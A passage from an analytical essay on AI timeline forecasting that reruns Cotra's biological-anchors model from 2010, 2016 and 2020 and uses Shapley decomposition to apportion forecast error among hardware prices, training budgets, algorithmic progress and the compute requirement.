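Some readers of Cotra's report changed the requirement themselves and got much earlier dates. Karnofsky wrote in his 2021 reply that he knew several people whose medians were 15 years away or less, based on their own reading of her analysis. In comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo says he thinks 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would probably be enough, where Cotra gives about even odds, and he puts less weight on the neural network anchors than she does. He also departs from her in expecting better algorithms to halve the requirement faster than every 2.5 years, counting occasional breakthroughs.

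The requirement has to fall a great deal to produce a very early date by itself. If "probably" means 80%, and all the probabilities below 1e35 rise in proportion, the median requirement falls to about 1e33 and the 2020 model gives 2042. If algorithms also improve fast enough to halve the requirement every 16 months, the date moves to 2037. For a median date of 2030, the requirement would have to be about 1e29 at Cotra's growth rates, or about 1e30 with the faster algorithmic progress.

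The best evidence for a lower computing requirement comes from Crox's update of Davidson's model, where lowering the requirement changed the forecast date slightly more than correcting the growth rates did. Crox's judgement of how much AI research current systems could automate is rough, but it is based on what AI can do with a known amount of computation. Moravec and Cotra could not observe this for systems as capable as today's.

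The lack of transformative AI so far also limits how low the requirement can be. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the median of the lifetime anchor. At Cotra's slower rate of progress, it was equivalent to 2e27 FLOP, which is below that median, so the lifetime anchor remains untested.

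## Dividing the error among inputs that influence one another

With Cotra's requirement, the central forecasts from 2010 and 2016 are 2057 and 2059. Replacing one assumed input at a time with its real value gives a first estimate of how much each contributed to those dates. The real budget in 2025 is $490 million, the estimated cost of Grok 4. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year since 2020. The third input is the price of hardware.

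### What happened to hardware prices

A dollar bought about 1e18 FLOP in 2025, two to five times as much as the forecasts from 2010, 2016 and 2020 had expected.

Epoch AI calculates the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, this average rose by about 49% a year after inflation (90% range: 36% to 66%), or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Comparing two Nvidia chips over a longer period gives the same rate. The GB300, a chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

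The 2010 run's central rate of 0.18 a year was therefore almost exactly right. The 2016 run's 0.15 was slightly low, and Cotra's 0.12 was lower still, although it matches the rate Epoch AI used for graphics cards in its 2023 study of training costs. Estimates also depend on numerical precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts performance at 32 bits, a higher precision than modern training typically uses.

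Precision and pricing also explain much of the 2016 miss. If 1e16 FLOP per dollar in 2016 had grown 37-fold, it would have reached 3.7e17 by 2025, still well short of 1e18. Forecasting growth that was too slow accounts for only about 0.2 of the 0.7 orders of magnitude of error. The rest probably comes from the high-precision benchmark behind the starting value.

An error this small is hard to measure. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as a new generation of chips took over. Performance per dollar also depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays close to the production cost while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

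### Replacing one input at a time

The real values stop in 2025, but the affordability dates are decades later, so each replacement needs a rule for the years after 2025. Here, hardware and algorithms start from their corrected 2025 levels and then improve at the rates of the original run. The extra algorithmic gain is added to the limit of five orders of magnitude.

Budgets are more awkward, because the corrected budget of $490 million is already above the $100 million at which the central budgets stop growing quickly. One option is to apply the slower growth from the start, so that the corrected budget grows by only 3% a year. The other is to let it double every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of American GDP, as Cotra assumed.

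| Input replaced | Change by 2025, 2010 run (orders of magnitude) | Date, 2010 run | Change by 2025, 2016 run (orders of magnitude) | Date, 2016 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2057 | – | 2059 |
| Price-performance | 0.3 | 2055 | 0.7 | 2055 |
| Training budget, then 3% growth a year | 3.4 | 2052 | 2.3 | 2054 |
| Training budget, then doubling every 2.5 years | 3.4 | 2043 | 2.3 | 2045 |
| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | 1.6 | 2048 | 1.6 | 2049 |

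The error in budgets was the largest in both runs when measured in orders of magnitude. It shifts the forecast by the most years only if budgets keep growing quickly after 2025. If budgets stall, correcting the error in algorithms moves the 2010 forecast by nine years and correcting the error in budgets moves it by five, even though the budget error in 2025 was about 60 times as large.

This happens because a stalled budget loses most of its lead over the forecast. In 2025 the real budget is about 2,700 times the 2010 forecast. By 2052 it has grown to $1.1 billion, but the forecast budget has reached $130 million, so the lead has shrunk to a factor of about eight. The lead in algorithms stays at 43-fold from 2025 on. If the budget instead doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches about $70 billion by 2043, and growth after 2025, which is forecast rather than observed, accounts for nine of the 14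 years that the correction is worth.

The result for algorithms similarly depends on whether the extra gain since 2020 counts towards the five-order limit. If it does, correcting the gain doesn't change either date, because both runs reach the limit anyway.

The rate of algorithmic progress is also the least certain of the real values. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gave a range of two- to fivefold a year, which would put the algorithmic error between 0.8 and 2.7 orders of magnitude. Budgets remain the largest error by 2025 throughout that range in the 2010 run, but not in the 2016 run.

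Other measurements widen the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs 600 times less to train. Cheaper hardware explains part of that saving, and the rest amounts to a little under twofold a year. Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who studied image recognition, found that the measured pace can vary about tenfold depending on how hard the target is. He put the halving time at 4 to 25 months. The hindcasts had the rate right if the halving time was 25 months, but if it was four months, algorithms were a larger source of error than budgets in both runs.

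### Averaging over the order of replacement

Another problem with replacing inputs one at a time is that the separate effects do not add up to the combined effect. In the 2010 run with a growing budget, correcting the budget alone brings the forecast forward by 14 years and correcting algorithms alone brings it forward by nine, a total of 23. Correcting both moves the forecast from 2057 to 2039, only 18 years.

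How much of the error is attributed to each input depends on the order in which they are corrected. Correcting the budget first moves the date from 2057 to 2043, and correcting algorithms then moves it to 2039. If algorithms are corrected first, they move the date to 2048, and the budget accounts for the remaining nine years. Each correction removes more years when it is made first, because it removes the slow years at the end of the forecast, when effective compute grows by 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. The second correction removes years in which effective compute grows more than twice as fast.

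A standard solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains of a joint effort among its participants. Each participant's share is their average contribution across every possible order of joining. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) applied the idea to measures of inequality, and economists now use it for many other outcomes that depend on several inputs.

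With two inputs there are two orders, so the calculation for the 2010 run is short:

budget = ½ × (2057 − 2043) + ½ × (2048 − 2039) = ½ × 14 + ½ × 9 = 11.5 years

algorithms = ½ × (2057 − 2048) + ½ × (2043 − 2039) = ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5 years

The two values add up to the full 18 years, of which the budget accounts for 64%. For the 2016 run, the same calculation gives 11 years for the budget and 7 for algorithms.

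If the budget stalls after 2025, the ranking reverses. Correcting both inputs then moves the 2010 forecast to 2044:

budget = ½ × (2057 − 2052) + ½ × (2048 − 2044) = ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5 years

algorithms = ½ × (2057 − 2048) + ½ × (2052 − 2044) = ½ × 9 + ½ × 8 = 8.5 years

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains why people favour this method. It is the only one with all four of these properties: the contributions add up to the total, the order in which the inputs are taken doesn't affect them, an input that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the contributions scale with the outcome. When the outcome is a sum, each input's Shapley value is its own term. This applies when the error is measured in orders of magnitude, so the budget error in the 2010 run is 3.4 orders of magnitude whichever input is taken first.

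So the averaging solves the problem of order, but the choice between measures remains. Research on AI progress has the same difficulty. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with roughly million-fold growth in training computation. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over a third of the combined growth. The paper also uses Shapley values to divide the improvement in how well models predict text. By that measure, algorithms' share was between 5% and 40%, depending on the pair of models compared. It was 19% from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) puts algorithms' share at 25% to 70%.

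Both studies found that computation became more important over time. But an input can drive most of the progress and still cause no error if the forecaster predicted it correctly, so this finding doesn't mean that forecasts of computation got worse.

### How low the requirement would have to be

We can't replace the estimated computing requirement with its real value, but we can calculate how wrong the estimate would have to be to matter more than the error in budgets. The answers below are for 2020 algorithms, for which Cotra's figure is 1e35 FLOP.

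| Measure | 2010 run | 2016 run |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude by 2025 | Below 4e31 | Below 5e32 |
| Years, if budgets double every 2.5 years after 2025 | Below about 2e32 | Below about 2e32 |
| Years, if budgets stall after 2025 | Below about 1.5e34 | Below about 2e34 |

Crox's estimate of 2e32 FLOP assumed 2022 algorithms. With 2020 algorithms, it would be about 1.8e33 FLOP if efficiency tripled each year. That is 1.7 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure, so on Crox's estimate the error in the compute requirement was about as large as the error in algorithmic progress. It was larger than the error in budgets only when measured in years, and only if budgets stall.

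An early arrival date would imply a lower requirement. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the 2010 forecast will be 9.9 orders of magnitude short at that point. How that shortfall divides among the inputs depends on how much training runs grow before then. The next table assumes algorithms keep tripling in efficiency and hardware keeps improving by 49% a year.

| Part of the 2028 shortfall in the 2010 run (orders of magnitude) | Largest run grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025 | Largest run stays at 5e26 FLOP |
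|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Training budget | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Computing requirement | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Implied requirement with 2020 algorithms | 1.5e32 FLOP | 3e30 FLOP |

Budgets remain the largest part of the error unless training runs grow slowly, in which case the requirement becomes the largest part, because a modest training run would have turned out to be enough. Slow growth deserves some weight, given how long Grok 4 has held the record for the largest training run. In the 2016 run of the model, budgets and the requirement contribute almost equally even with fast growth, at 3.0 and 2.8.

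The order of replacement matters even more here. Lowering the requirement to 1.5e32 FLOP before correcting anything else moves the 2010 forecast 14 years earlier, from 2057 to 2043. At the growth rates measured since 2020, 1e35 FLOP is affordable in 2031, so lowering the requirement last moves the forecast only three years earlier. Both calculations are correct, so people can use them to argue either that the requirement caused much of the error or that it caused little.

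### What made budgets rise

All these calculations treat the inputs as independent, as if budgets would have risen by the same amount with the algorithms of 2010. That is hard to believe, because a company pays for a large training run when it expects a good model, and better algorithms make a good model more likely.

The hindcasts show almost none of the influence of algorithmic progress on spending, because algorithmic progress before 2020 cancels out and gets no share of the error. By 2020, the budget forecast from 2010 was already 2.2 orders of magnitude too low, out of an eventual 3.4. AlexNet and the Transformer came out during that decade and gave companies a reason to spend more, but the accounting assigns the whole increase to budgets.

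Epoch AI argues that algorithmic progress generally raises spending on computation in two ways. Better algorithms let a company get more from a very large run, which makes such runs more worthwhile. They also make AI services cheaper, and where those services can replace other inputs, such as human labour, customers buy so much more that total spending rises. The main evidence is that spending on computation rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient.

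That evidence refutes the idea that efficiency must reduce spending, but it can't show how much of the increase algorithms caused. Carl Shulman makes the general point in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that if two inputs always rise together, the data can't show which one contributed more. He suggests looking at experiments that combine old software with new hardware, and at shocks that affect only one input.

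Epoch AI reports that spending on ordinary computing grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, while prices fell enormously. Prices kept falling after the dot-com crash, but computing's share of GDP has since shrunk to about 0.6%. Cheaper computation raised that share only as long as people kept finding valuable new uses for it. A forecaster in 2010 who knew only the previous ten years of this history would have had some reason to expect flat budgets.

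The link between algorithmic progress and the size of the largest training run also seems to have weakened recently. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computation was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. But the largest known run had not grown, so better methods for the later stages of training probably raised total spending while limiting the budget for any single run.

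Influence in the other direction, from computation to algorithms, is easier to document. In a review published by Epoch AI, University of Chicago researchers found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. They add that these changes can look modest in small experiments, so a laboratory without much computation might never notice them. If so, the budgets in the 2010 and 2016 forecasts would have slowed algorithmic progress too.

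DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a partial counterexample. Its V3 model matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the computation, so the company with the largest run doesn't always find the best methods. But a tenth of Llama's computation is about 4e24 FLOP, still more than either central forecast for the largest run in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how much these influences could change the shares. In the 2010 run, budgets account for 64% of the error in effective compute by 2025. If half of the algorithmic error resulted from larger budgets, the budget share rises to 79%. If half of the budget error resulted from better algorithms, the budget share falls to 32%. The available evidence doesn't rule out either case.

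One cautious response is to treat budgets and algorithms as a single group, which the Shapley method allows for inputs that move together. Combined, they account for 94% of the error by 2025 in the 2010 run and 86% in the 2016 run. The division between them is much less certain than their total.

### The shares for 2010, 2016 and 2020

The final table adds hardware prices as a third input, so there are six possible orders. It uses fractions of years, so its totals differ slightly from the whole-year dates above. All the shares take Cotra's requirement as given, so they leave out any error in it.

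| Vantage year | Measure | Total error | Price-performance | Training budget | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Orders of magnitude by 2025 | 5.4 | 6% | 64% | 30% |
| | Years, budget keeps doubling | 18.2 | 6% | 60% | 33% |
| | Years, budget stalls | 14.0 | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| 2016 | Orders of magnitude by 2025 | 4.6 | 14% | 50% | 35% |
| | Years, budget keeps doubling | 19.0 | 13% | 54% | 33% |
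| | Years, budget stalls | 14.2 | 21% | 27% | 51% |
| 2020 | Orders of magnitude by 2025 | 1.9 | 22% | −16% | 95% |
| | Years, with Cotra's budget growth | 5.2 | 22% | −16% | 95% |

The budget share in 2020 is negative because Cotra expected a larger budget than the real one, which offset part of her other errors. Percentages describe such a case poorly, as Audoly and colleagues warn. Correcting her algorithms brings the date forward by 4.9 years, correcting her prices brings it forward by 1.1 years, and correcting her budget delays it by 0.9 years. In the simplified model, then, the budget error went in the opposite direction from the others, although Astral Codex Ten says that her smaller errors all went in the same direction as the large one.

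On every measure, budgets account for a smaller share of the error when the forecast starts from a later year. The drop between 2010 and 2016 is small enough that the guessed starting budgets could have caused it. But the drop is larger when the 2010 forecast starts from $50, the cost of that year's largest training run, and the 2016 forecast starts from $660,000. Budgets then account for 71% of the error by 2025 in the 2010 forecast and 40% in the 2016 forecast.

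This fall occurred because real budget growth came closer to the assumed rate, and because the 2016 forecast had nine years in which to go wrong while the 2010 forecast had fifteen. Budgets grew from $50 in 2010 to $490 million in 2025, or by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, but from 2016 onwards they grew by only 0.32 a year. Both central paths assume that budgets double every two years, so the fall is not due to better forecasting.

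The change between 2016 and 2020 is different, because by then a forecaster could see the trend. Astral Codex Ten says that training runs began growing much faster around 2010, and that Cotra's forecast already took this into account. A forecaster in 2010 would have had no data on the faster growth.
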